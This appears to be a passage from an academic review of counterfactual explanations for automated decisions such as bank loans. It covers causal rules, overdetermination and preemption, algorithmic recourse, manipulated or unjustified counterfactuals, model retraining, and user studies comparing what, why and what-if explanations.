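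White and d'Avila Garcez argue that counterfactuals explain little without a causal equation to support them. In their example, the bank refused Mr Jones on $32,000 and told him that $35,000 would have been enough. We can write the two possibilities that this left open as rules, where *MBA* is 1 for someone enrolled on the course and 0 for everyone else:

$$\text{Rule A: grant the loan if } \mathit{income}\geq 35{,}000$$

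$$\text{Rule B: grant the loan if } \mathit{income}+1{,}000\times\mathit{MBA}\geq 35{,}000$$

| Applicant | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Jones, $32,000, no MBA | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mr Jones with $35,000, no MBA | Grant | Grant |
| Next applicant, $34,000, on an MBA | Refuse | Grant |

The rules give the same decision for Mr Jones but different decisions for the next applicant, so someone who knew only what the bank told Mr Jones could not predict the next applicant's decision.

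The gap can matter to Mr Jones. A third rule might grant loans only to people earning between $35,000 and $39,999, perhaps because the model has picked up a quirk in its training data. This rule also fits everything he knows, but under it the bank would refuse him again if his next job paid $40,000. He probably assumes that more income can only help, which is a sensible assumption about banks but doesn't follow from the counterfactual.

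White and d'Avila Garcez list other things that a person can't learn from a counterfactual, such as the relative importance of different causes and whether they interact. Their software, CLEAR, is meant to fill this gap. It fits an equation to the model's behaviour around one person's case, then compares the equation with real counterfactuals from the model. In one example based on a public set of personal records, changing a person's status to married moved the model's prediction to 0.57, while the equation gave 0.61. CLEAR reports the difference of 0.04 as an error, so users can see how far to trust the equation. Because the equation is a local approximation, it may be wrong about people unlike the one whose case it was fitted to.

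### Adding more counterfactuals

A bank could give Mr Jones several counterfactuals, and one that mentioned the MBA would distinguish rule A from rule B. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved that if the model may be arbitrarily complex, no finite number of counterfactuals can rule out any pattern of decisions about other people.

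Their proof compares what someone knows before and after an explanation. Before it, Mr Jones knows only that the model refused him, so the true model could be any member of the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, which contains every model of the relevant type that gives him the same score. After it, the true model must belong to the smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, whose members also fit the counterfactual. Now take a random sample *S* of other applicants. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero,

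$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S$$

The bar followed by *S* means we look only at the models' outputs for the people in the sample. To satisfy the formula, an explanation must rule out at least one pattern of outputs that was possible before it. An explanation could do this and still be of little use.

An ordinary counterfactual gives a changed application that the model would accept, but does not guarantee that it is the closest one. It fails even this test for continuous functions and for decision trees of unlimited depth. For any pattern of sample outputs that was possible beforehand, we can find a model that produces it, refuses Mr Jones and accepts him at $35,000. This is because a flexible model can match an additional point with a tiny local adjustment. It can match further points in the same way, so extra counterfactuals do not help.

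Counterfactuals are more informative in two cases. If the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest, the applicant learns that the model must refuse everyone whose application differs less from his. Mr Jones would then know that $34,000 with nothing else changed was not enough. However, Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods rely on searches that don't guarantee this. Counterfactuals are also more informative when the user knows that the model is simple, such as a decision tree of limited depth. Such a tree can make only a limited number of distinctions, and one of them is needed to fit the counterfactual.

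The theorem concerns what a user can exclude with certainty, and people rarely need certainty. Someone who thinks that a bank's model is probably smooth can reasonably take the $35,000 statement as evidence about people who earn $36,000. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. Their result still suggests an easy improvement. If the bank can truthfully add that a higher income never counts against an applicant, Mr Jones can rule out the third rule and stop worrying about the job that pays $40,000. Adding this small part of the causal rule makes the counterfactual much more useful.

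### How much a rule explains

Some rules explain more than others. Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock judged the depth of an explanation by the range of questions about changed circumstances that one can answer correctly using its generalisation. An applicant told "You need £45,000" learns what would happen at one income. An applicant told "Repayments may not exceed a set share of your income" can also work out what would happen with a smaller loan or a longer term. A rule that covered other banks' models as well would be deeper still.

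Covering more cases does not by itself make a rule useful. A table of the model's output for every possible application would contain the answer to every question about that model, but nobody could read it, and it would not show what the accepted applications have in common. The rule "the system refuses applications with a disqualifying feature" also covers every refusal, but it helps nobody because it doesn't identify which feature disqualified this applicant. A useful rule groups cases that the model treats alike and leaves out features that made no difference to the decision being explained.

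A single counterfactual can seem to explain a lot because the listener supplies a general rule. People know roughly how lenders treat income, so when they are told that an income of £45,000 would have got them the loan, they infer a minimum. A counterfactual about an unfamiliar input would tell them much less. "Your application would have succeeded if the third digit of your postcode had been a 7" may be true, but few people could infer from it how the model would treat other applicants.

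### Explanations that guide action

Knowing the model's rule is still not enough when a person wants to act. Beckers considers a bank that grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant who earns 75,000 and started with a deposit of 2,500 has savings of 25,000. The total is 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

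If savings stayed at 25,000, the applicant would need an income just over 100,000. Wachter and colleagues' definition produces this counterfactual because it keeps all other variables constant. But a higher income would also increase the applicant's savings. At an income of 85,000, savings would be 28,000 and the total exactly 225,000, so any income above 85,000 would be enough. Both counterfactuals are true, but they give different incomes because only the first holds savings fixed.

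Either figure could mislead an applicant. One who hears "100,000" may give up on a loan that was within reach. One who hears "85,000" may conclude that savings don't matter, spend some, and be refused again.

Beckers's solution is for an explanation to state which variables have to stay at their present values and which ones people must leave free to respond as usual. Holding savings at 25,000 differs from leaving them free, because it overrides their normal connection with income. The bank could say, "An income just over 85,000 would have been enough with the same initial deposit, provided that you went on saving as you do now." Beckers proves that the different readings coincide when no input affects another, but facts about a person's life are rarely that independent.

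His account also shows why a reliable prediction can lead to bad advice. Suppose that everyone with more than a million in savings rents a safety deposit box at the bank. A model could learn from past records that applicants with boxes always get their loans. The pattern holds, but renting a box would not help an applicant get a loan, since the earlier applicants got theirs because of their savings.

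The longer statement is hard to write in practice because the bank needs to know how income affects savings, and it has only partial knowledge of its customers' lives, even though it knows its own model completely. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of causal connections like this one but acknowledges that it is hard to obtain.

### When part of the causal story is enough

White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a full causal equation may be too complicated for most people. They suggest that a data scientist might want every term, while a bank customer might need only a chart of the most important inputs and a few counterfactuals. This concession is reasonable, but it doesn't leave the customer with counterfactuals alone, because the chart also shows which inputs carried the most weight in the rule.

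A customer may not need even that, depending on what they want to do. If Mr Jones only wants the loan and can soon earn exactly $35,000, the counterfactual may be all he needs, as long as nothing else changes. He doesn't need the rule about MBAs, but someone who advises many applicants does, because she has to predict what will happen to people whose cases differ from his.

Accurate advice can hide the main reason for a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a bank's system that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mostly because of age. Two counterfactuals are true in this case. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, and they would also have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The applicant can act only on the second counterfactual, so a bank that selects for useful advice will give that one, and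 the applicant will not learn that age counted most.

They compare this with a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. He could truthfully tell his tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed several fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture or books there. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but it wrongly makes them responsible for the fire's spread. The example is deliberately absurd, and it works because the tenants' conduct was never the issue. A loan applicant's debts, however, may be a proper concern of the bank even if age is not.

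On Lewis's view, the statement about debt and income still explains something, since it gives information about the causal history of the refusal. But people who ask for a reason usually take the answer to be the main one. A bank could avoid this misunderstanding by presenting the statement as advice and giving the main reason separately, but it would need more than the closest counterfactual to identify that reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh stipulate that age was both the input with the most weight and the one in the closest counterfactual. Alex's case shows that these can be different inputs.

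Baron's claim that contesting a decision properly requires complete information about its causes is too strong for an applicant who already has the right counterfactual. If changing only Alex's race would have changed the decision, race was a cause, and he can complain without knowing the other causes. But if the counterfactuals he receives concern only income and debt, he needs the complete list to rule out race as a cause, because they are equally compatible with a model that ignores race and one that penalises him for it.

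## Cases in which description and counterfactuals give the wrong reason or none

The counterfactuals given to Sara and Mr Jones left out a good deal, but each named at least one input that had made a difference. A bank can also accurately tell an applicant what its system did, and what it would have done with different inputs, and still leave them with the wrong reason or none. A very small loan system is enough to show how this can happen.

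### Two faults, each enough for a refusal

Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose income is below £30,000 or whose debt exceeds 40% of income. An applicant earns £28,000 and owes £12,600, which is 45% of income. The system receives income and the debt percentage as separate inputs, so the bank can rerun it with only one of them changed.

| Income entered | Debt entered | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £28,000 | 45% | Refuse (the real application) |
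| £30,000 | 45% | Refuse |
| £28,000 | 40% | Refuse |
| £30,000 | 40% | Grant |

This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more factors are each enough to produce the outcome. If the applicant asks whether their income caused the refusal, the bank can truthfully answer that it would also have refused them on £30,000. If they ask about debt, they get a similar answer. An applicant who thinks a cause must make a difference to the outcome will conclude that neither income nor debt mattered, even though the application had no other faults.

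The applicant now has a false belief about causes, although every answer was true. The applicant would therefore expect the bank to lend to a friend who earns £28,000 and owes nothing, but the bank would refuse the friend too.

Software that searches for the smallest change does better because it can alter several inputs at once, so it would find the last row of the table. But the statement "on £30,000, with debts of 40%, you would have got the loan" could also be true of a bank that ignores debt. The applicant also needs to be told that neither change alone would have been enough. They can then work out that either fault alone was enough for the bank to refuse the loan.

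Another repair is to state what a loan requires. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates reasons that are necessary for a different outcome from reasons that are sufficient for one, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason, tailored to a single case. An income of £30,000 would not have been sufficient for this applicant, so such a method cannot offer it alone. But it was necessary, so the bank could tell the applicant, "We never lend to anyone who earns less than £30,000," which is part of the causal rule.

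### A test for actual causes

Changing one input at a time is a version of what lawyers call the but-for test, on which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a test that copes with cases where this one fails. It revises a definition that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001. The definition covers actual causes, such as the faulty brakes that led to one particular accident, and not general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A suspected cause has to meet three conditions:

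1. The suspected cause and the outcome both really occurred.
2. Some change to the suspected cause would have prevented the outcome, provided that we may freeze any other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the suspected cause meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

$$Y_{X=x',\,W=w}(u)\neq y$$

Here *Y* is the result, such as the bank's decision, and *y* is its actual value, such as "refuse". *X* is the suspected cause, which may combine several variables, and *x*′ is a value it did not have. *W* is the group of frozen variables, *w* their actual values, and *u* the background circumstances. The formula means that if we set *X* to *x*′ and freeze *W* at *w*, the result is no longer *y*.

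In the loan case, changing only the income to £30,000 does not prevent the refusal, even if we freeze the debt percentage, because we may only freeze it at its actual value of 45%. Changing only the debt fails for the same reason. Changing both prevents the refusal, so the low income and the high debt together are the actual cause, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He gets the same result for a forest fire when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire.

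The two earlier versions of the definition also let us set other variables to values they never had. We could then imagine the debt at 40%, see that income would have decided the outcome, and call income a cause in its own right. Halpern grants that this has some appeal. The stricter version has the advantage of distinguishing a fire that needed only one of two sparks from a fire that needed both, because each spark is a full cause only when both were needed. Halpern also admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that he can hope at best to show that it is useful. The choice matters little to the applicant, because both versions include income and debt in the answer.

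### A cause with a backup behind it

Suppose a bank's system runs a fraud filter before it checks credit scores. If the filter flags an application, the system refuses it and stops. Otherwise, it looks up the credit score and refuses anyone below 600. The filter flags an applicant whose score is 540. The bank can truthfully tell them, "Without the fraud flag, we would still have refused you." This suggests that the flag didn't cause the refusal, but it did, and the system never looked at the score.

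Philosophers use the term "preemption" for cases in which one factor produces an outcome before a second factor, which would also have produced it, can act. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but we don't say that Billy broke it.

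If our model contains only the flag, the score and the decision, the fraud case has the same structure as the income and debt case, so the definition makes the flag and the score a joint cause. Halpern solves this by adding variables for what each thrower's rock did. For the bank, the added variables are whether the filter refused the application and whether the credit check refused it. The credit check did not, because it never ran. If we freeze that fact and remove the flag, nothing refuses the application, so the flag is an actual cause. If we instead raise the score to 650, the filter still refuses the application whatever we freeze, so the score is neither a cause nor part of one.

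A log of the system's steps would record the added variables: "Fraud filter: refused. Credit check: not run." A plain what-explanation therefore corrects the misleading counterfactual. The counterfactual also improves the log, because someone who saw only the log would expect to get the loan once the bank had cleared up the flag. An applicant who has both knows what caused the refusal and that removing the cause would not be enough. This is a reason to combine description with counterfactuals, even though the two together still don't explain why the filter flagged the application.

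The repair matters most to an honest applicant whom the filter flagged by mistake. The counterfactual alone would give them no reason to complain about the flag, so it fails the standard of providing grounds to contest the decision, even though it correctly described how to get the loan.

A log of which step ran does not help the applicant with too little income and too much debt. The entry would be "Affordability check: refused", the same as for someone with only one of these faults. A more detailed log might help. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire came about (by lightning only, by the match only, or by both) makes the lightning and the match each a cause. The bank's equivalent would be the entry "failed both tests". An applicant who read this and knew that one failure was enough would have the correct explanation. But the bank would then have told them part of the rule.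 Also, a neural network that combines income and debt into one score has no separate tests to log.

Even simple code may not produce that entry. Many programming languages stop evaluating an "or" as soon as one condition is true. If the programmer wrote the income test first, the debt test never runs for this applicant, and the log records only income. Halpern discusses a model of the fire with this structure, in which lightning is the only cause and the match is not even part of a cause. If the debt test came first, debt would be the only cause, although the two programs make the same decision about every applicant. Naming only income correctly describes how the program ran, but the applicant may then raise their income to £30,000 and be refused again because of the debt limit. The bank can prevent this by adding the counterfactual that the higher income would not have been enough.

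### Why this outcome and not the other

The applicant probably wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, uses Halpern's definition to state what would answer such a question. He starts from the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of what did not happen.

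Miller turns this into a pair of values for the same variable or group of variables. The actual value must be at least part of a cause of what happened, and the alternative value must be at least part of a cause of the other outcome in some situation that the model allows. The pair must leave out anything that is the same in both situations and otherwise include as much as possible. His example is a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. If someone asks why it labelled a picture as a bee rather than a fly, the answer includes the stinger and the four wings instead of two, but not the six legs, which flies also have.

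This definition handles overdetermination well. Because part of a cause is enough, it picks out both differences between the refusal and a loan: an income of £28,000 instead of £30,000, and debts of 45% instead of 40%. Miller complains that most software for answering "why not" questions returns a counterfactual case without pointing out the difference. The difference is obvious with two inputs, but with fifty the user would have to search for it.

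Preemption causes more trouble. The low credit score did not help cause the refusal, so the definition lists only the fraud flag. Yet removing the flag would not have produced a loan, because the score would then have led to a refusal. This seems to be a counterexample to the article's theorem that making all the listed changes brings about the alternative outcome. The proof assumes that the list includes anything that would still block the alternative, but the list omits idle backups like the credit score. A correct answer to "why did you refuse me rather than lend to me?" can therefore be poor advice on how to get a loan.

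### Advice that fails when people follow it

The applicant who earns £28,000 and owes £12,600 may not care which fault caused the refusal as long as they can get the loan next time. They learn from the last row of the table that they need an income of £30,000 and debts of 40% of income. If they find a job that pays £30,000, their current debt would be 42% of their income, so they would also have to pay off £600. But on £31,500 the same debt would be exactly 40%, with nothing to pay off. The bank could not discover this by changing one input at a time, because each rerun with a higher income left the percentage at 45%. Even on £31,500, the bank would refuse again if the applicant borrowed £3,000 to buy a car for the new job, because the debt would rise to almost 50% of income.

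Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, trace failures of this kind to the assumptions that the differences between a person's real inputs and the counterfactual inputs are a list of things to do, and that larger differences take more effort. They prove that following the counterfactual is guaranteed to work if the features the person changes don't affect any others, but not otherwise. The person could restore the guarantee by keeping every other feature fixed, but this may be difficult or impossible.

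In the loan example that Beckers adapted from this article, the counterfactual advice was to get a larger pay rise than the applicant needed. Advice can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who want a better rice harvest but can choose only where to put their paddy. The counterfactual advice might be to move to higher ground, but if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres, the colder air may cancel the benefit and leave the predicted harvest unchanged. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention a recommendation to gain weight while lowering one's body mass index, which nobody could follow.

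The repair that Karimi and colleagues propose is to search for the cheapest action instead of the smallest change to the inputs:

$$A^{*}=\arg\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{class}(m(x_{A}))\neq\mathrm{class}(m(x))$$

*A* is the set of actions the person takes, and $x_A$ is their features after those actions have had all their effects. To compute $x_A$, the program first uses the person's current data to work out what the equations leave unexplained about them, such as savings beyond what their income predicts. It then applies the actions and recalculates every feature that depends on them. If the causal equations are right, the best actions found this way never require more effort than those taken from a counterfactual.

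The researchers tested this on a public set of German credit records. One 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months was classed by the model as a risky customer. The advice from the ordinary search was to wait six years. The advice from the new method was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months and take 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than the new advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on equations they fitted to the same kind of records, and no real borrower followed either kind of advice.

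The method's reliability depends on the quality of its causal knowledge. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a compromise that requires only knowledge of which features affect which, not the exact equations, and finds advice with a high probability of success.

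Causal equations may still leave out how long a change takes and how it affects the rest of a person's life. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider someone who would qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in their job. If earning the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they may as well wait. If they need the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, it is more useful to tell them about income. Someone else may be about to change jobs for the health insurance, which they would miss out on if they followed advice to stay put. A lender could tailor its advice by collecting data on applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this would invade applicants' privacy in order to respect their autonomy.

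### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so whoever explains it has to choose among them. Part of that choice depends on the cost function. Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders that scale their inputs by the spread of their own data, as many methods do. A year of employment then equals $5,000 of income for one lender and $10,000 for the other, so the two may give the same applicant different explanations. The scales are also unrelated to how hard it would be for the applicant to earn the money or stay in the job.

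A lender can also choose which favourable outcome to explain. Banks set interest rates as well as accepting or refusing applicants, so a counterfactual has to lead to a loan at a particular rate. Barocas and colleagues imagine a careful borrower who wants only a cheap loan. She is told that a higher income would have got her a loan, but not that the loan would have been expensive, or that paying off debt might have got her a better rate. The bank can pick the most profitable rate and explain how to reach it without telling her anything false.

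The choice of counterfactual can also hide discrimination. Suppose the bank's system requires an income of £30,000 from men and £35,000 from women, and refuses a woman who earns £32,000 and has no debts. She would have got the loan if she had earned £35,000, and she would have got it on £32,000 if she had been a man. Both counterfactuals are true, but only the second reveals the discrimination. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, use a similar case to argue that an explanation needs to be more than true. They suggest that people ask for an explanation because a decision conflicts with their beliefs. An adequate explanation must show them which belief to revise and reveal any bias that may be unfair to them.

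The income counterfactual meets the first of these requirements, because the woman had thought £32,000 was enough. It fails the second, so it also fails the standard of grounds to contest. Baron's dishonest bank exploited the same gap by adjusting its measure of distance. Asher and colleagues add that the gap exists because counterfactuals leave things out, which also gives them their main advantage of being short and easy to grasp. In principle, software can expand a counterfactual into a logically complete explanation, but for large models the calculation may be very slow and the result too complicated to read.

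The most common proposal for limiting the explainer's power is to give people several varied counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, or a tool for trying out changes themselves. Applicants could then choose the change that suits them, and a woman using the tool could enter "male" and see whether the decision changed, if the bank let users change that input. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist, because enough answers would reveal the whole model. A rule about what the explainer must disclose, such as the one Asher and colleagues propose, would reveal less of the model, but somebody would have to decide in advance which biases count as unfair.

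### Searches that go wrong

Besides choosing among the counterfactuals its software finds, a bank could train its model so that the software finds the wrong ones. Many programs search for a counterfactual by starting from the applicant's real data and repeatedly making the small change that most improves the result. They stop when no small change helps, so they may miss a better counterfactual nearby.

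Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed how a lender could favor men without an auditor noticing. They trained neural networks so that the counterfactual search returned changes of about equal size for men and women, which an auditor would take as a sign of fairness. They also trained each network so that if the lender made a small secret adjustment to men's records before the search, it returned a much smaller change for them. In one example, the adjustment added half a year to age.

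| Data | Disadvantaged group | Other group | Other group after the secret adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records (women and men) | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 |
| US crime data (mostly Black and other communities) | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |

The figures are average sizes of the recommended change for the search method that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The same trick worked on three other search methods, where the recommended changes shrank by a factor of about two to four and a half after the adjustment. For Wachter and colleagues' method, the manipulated networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so checking accuracy would not have exposed them.

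All these counterfactuals are true, because the network would accept the altered applications, but they are wrongly presented as the smallest changes that work. The women are therefore advised to change more than they need to, which fails the recourse standard, and the auditor loses grounds to contest the model. Slack and colleagues found three defences. Starting the search from slightly randomised data cut the advantage in the crime data from about twenty times to 1.2 times, though the network trained under that condition was less accurate. Searching over fewer inputs and using smaller networks also helped. They also call for searches that guarantee the closest counterfactual, which would remove the weakness the trick depends on. The attack assumes that the lender knows which search the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues tested it only on neural networks.

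A search can also go wrong without any dishonesty. Complex models sometimes behave oddly in small regions where they had no training data. A lending model might refuse nearly everyone with an income around £24,000, yet accept applicants between £23,400 and £23,450 by an accident of training. For someone on £23,300, the closest counterfactual would then be "if you had earned £23,400".

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such counterfactuals unjustified. They define a counterfactual as justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the model's decision changing along the way. No such path leads out of a pocket. To test for pockets, they generated many artificial cases around a person, grouped those that received the other decision into connected clusters, and checked whether each cluster reached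 a real case. One simple model had a pocket even though it classified 98% of the test data correctly. They report that the risk was high in several datasets, and that most existing methods did not distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones.

An unjustified counterfactual is bad for prediction, because it is true of almost nobody else, and for recourse, because a person would have to land within a very narrow range of values. Laugel and colleagues want explanations to stay connected to real cases, and give the example of a doctor, for whom an explanation with no basis in medical cases would be useless or dangerous. That is the right fix for people who need advice. But an auditor needs to see the unjustified counterfactuals, because a model that accepts people on £23,400 and refuses them on £24,000 has a defect, and a method that reports only justified counterfactuals would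 hide it.

### Models that change after the advice

Suppose the applicant with £12,600 of debt takes the bank's advice, finds a job that pays £31,500 and comes back a year later. By then the bank has retrained its system, which now requires £33,000 and refuses them again. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders retrain credit models routinely, for example after a recession. Explanations can even cause such a change, if so many borrowers follow them that the old patterns in the data no longer hold.

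Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect the applicant completely, but it would move the risk to the lender, which might have to lend on terms it now knows to be unsafe. The lender would then have good reason to put time limits on its advice or make it vaguer.

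Technical repairs are designed to produce advice that will still work after a range of changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes several approaches. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, one method gives a probability that the advice will still work despite the randomness of retraining. Others protect against any change in the model's internal numbers within stated limits, or against shifts in future data. In the loan case, such a method might have recommended £34,000. The applicant would then have met the limit when it rose to £33,000, but would have had a less accurate idea of why the bank originally refused them.

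It is hard to tell from the published results how well these methods work. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) finds that scores from different articles are not comparable, because researchers tested their methods against different kinds of model change. A guarantee that holds for limited changes to a model's internal numbers is little evidence of what happens when a lender retrains the model. A method can also get a misleadingly high score if it gives only some applicants an answer or asks them to make very large changes. The article therefore recommends reporting robustness together with the share of people who received an answer and the size of the changes the method asks for.

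Advice can fail even when the model stays the same, because the bank's record of a person may have gaps. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) removed values from people's records before asking for advice. With one value missing, recommendations from methods designed to be robust had a median success rate of 0.856, compared with 0.713 for other methods. Yet all but one of the methods always produced a counterfactual that the model accepted. A bank that checks only whether its model accepts the altered application will overestimate how often its advice works.

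The applicant who returns with £31,500 now also wants to know why the bank refused them after telling them that this would be enough. Miller defines questions that compare two real situations, including situations with different models, and an answer may have to cite the change in the model. He knew of no existing software that answered such questions. The new system's log will correctly show that it refused the application on income, and its new counterfactual will correctly give £33,000 as enough, but the applicant can't learn from either that the bank moved the limit.

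## Experiments comparing what, what-if and why explanations

The applicant with too little income and too much debt heard only true statements but still could not tell why the bank refused. A constructed case like this can show what an explanation leaves out, but not how often people miss the omitted part or whether they would understand it if they were told. To find out, researchers have given groups of people different kinds of explanation of the same system and tested what each group learned.

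### Learning a small decision tree

One of the earliest and still most useful of these experiments is the second in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), in which Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami asked 158 people to learn how a small decision tree worked. A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests to its inputs, such as whether a value is above some threshold. Everyone saw examples of the tree's inputs and outputs. One group saw only these, and each of the other four also got answers to one kind of question: why, why not, how to or what if.

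In the test that followed, people who had received why-explanations got 80.0% of the answers right, compared with 74.2% for why-not explanations and 61.7% for no explanation. People with what-if help did no better than people with no explanation. They had also seen what the system did in each example, so they had a description plus a way to explore possibilities, which is close to the commentators' combination.

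The why-explanations worked because each one gave the learner one branch of the causal rule, including its thresholds. Suppose a decision tree uses a wristband's readings to decide whether the wearer is exercising. A why-explanation might be "It decided 'exercising' because the heart rate was above 110 and the pace was above 5". A learner who has seen a few such branches knows the whole tree.

A why-not explanation for the same tree contains the same information. If there are only two possible outputs, "Why didn't it decide 'resting'?" and "Why did it decide 'exercising'?" have logically equivalent answers. Yet people who received why-not explanations learned fewer of the rules, so what people learn from an explanation depends on more than the information it contains. They probably learned less because they had to think about an output that had not occurred, then reverse the answer to get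 the rule for the one that had.

Why-not explanations don't always come second. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of research on self-driving cars, reports an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which why-not explanations helped understanding more than why, what-if or how explanations did. Passengers know how people normally drive, so they may have had a specific alternative in mind, whereas people learning an unfamiliar decision tree had no expectation that a why-not answer could correct.

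People in the experiment learned more from reasons than from trials they chose themselves, but the experiment did not test counterfactuals chosen by the system. The poor result for what-if help is therefore weaker evidence against counterfactual explanations than it looks. Suppose the pace is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the output changes somewhere in that range. The change could come in any of nine places, so even a methodical learner may need four trials to find it, and few people are methodical. A system can use its own rule to find the change for them. If the real pace was 9 and the closest counterfactual is "at a pace of 5, it would have decided 'resting'", the threshold must lie between 5 and 6.

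Nobody in this experiment was trying to follow a live event either, so it says little about the commentators' situation.

### Watching a match with extra text

Dodge and colleagues suggested three possible causes for the commentators' habit of leaving out reasons: an expert audience may not need them, viewers may be unable to take them in during a live match, or commentators may find them too hard to produce. *Wait But Why* tested these possibilities with 111 players of Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight on a fixed map.

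All participants watched the first ten minutes of a professional match with live commentary and could not pause it. One group saw only the broadcast. The other two also had a map beside the video, where a marker appeared for each of twelve events. Clicking on a marker opened a short text. One group read what-explanations, which summarised in a sentence or two what the commentators had said. The other read why-explanations, each written by one of three expert players, who could study the recording at leisure and were told to connect the event to others in a causal sequence. Afterwards, participants rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale and answered seven multiple-choice questions about the match.

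| Group | Average recall, out of 7 | Average mental effort, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast only | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Broadcast and what-texts | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Broadcast and why-texts | 4.64 | 6.20 |

The groups differed significantly in recall (*p* = 0.019) and effort (*p* = 0.024). Compared with the broadcast-only group, the what group remembered significantly more and the why group reported significantly more effort. No other pair of groups differed significantly on either measure.

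The article concludes that why-explanations are too demanding during a live match and lower performance on the recall task. Its figures don't support the claim about recall. The why group remembered more than the people who had only the broadcast, and the gap between the what and why groups was 0.39 questions. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error of that gap is roughly 0.42, so chance could easily have produced it.

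The questions also favoured the what-texts. Each question asked for the main player in an event, such as the player who landed the first attack. The researchers chose such questions because only one group had received reasons. This was fair to the other two groups, but the experiment did not test whether anyone had learned a reason from the why-texts.

Length is another problem, because the why-texts averaged 75 words and the what-texts 22. At 238 words a minute, the article's figure for normal reading speed, reading all twelve why-texts would have taken nearly four of the ten minutes, compared with just over one minute for the what-texts. The researchers acknowledge that length probably contributed to the effort ratings. A 22-word reason might have taken viewers no more effort than a 22-word description.

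Even the advantage of the what-texts over the plain broadcast may have come from repetition or emphasis rather than description. The texts repeated what viewers had just heard, and the markers showed them which events mattered. No group saw markers without text, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The researchers also excluded anyone who opened fewer than half of their texts, which screened the text groups for diligence but not the broadcast-only group. Skill does not explain the result, since the what group had the lowest average player rating.

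*Wait But Why* presents its findings as support for the idea that commentators approximate reasons by combining "what" with "what could happen", but its experiment varied only the first of these. No group received texts about what could happen, and all three heard whatever forecasts the commentators made.

### Reasons short enough to use at once

A reason can still help drivers, who have even less time than viewers. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), a study of when people want explanations from self-driving cars, describes an earlier driving-simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Pedestrians ahead") drove better, and drivers preferred this kind of message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

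"Pedestrians ahead" is shorter than the description it was compared with, and it shows the driver where to look. The commentators' reasons took time to give because they had to link a move to something a scout had seen minutes earlier. Time pressure doesn't justify leaving out a cause that is in plain view and takes two words to state.

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) found a similar pattern in a small study of automated homes, *From Facts to Foils*. They wrote software that produces counterfactual explanations for buildings run by simple rules, such as a rule that turns on a lamp, and asked 17 people to compare these with ordinary causal explanations. Participants preferred the causal explanations for their simpler language and when time was short, but preferred the counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem, because these described what to do.

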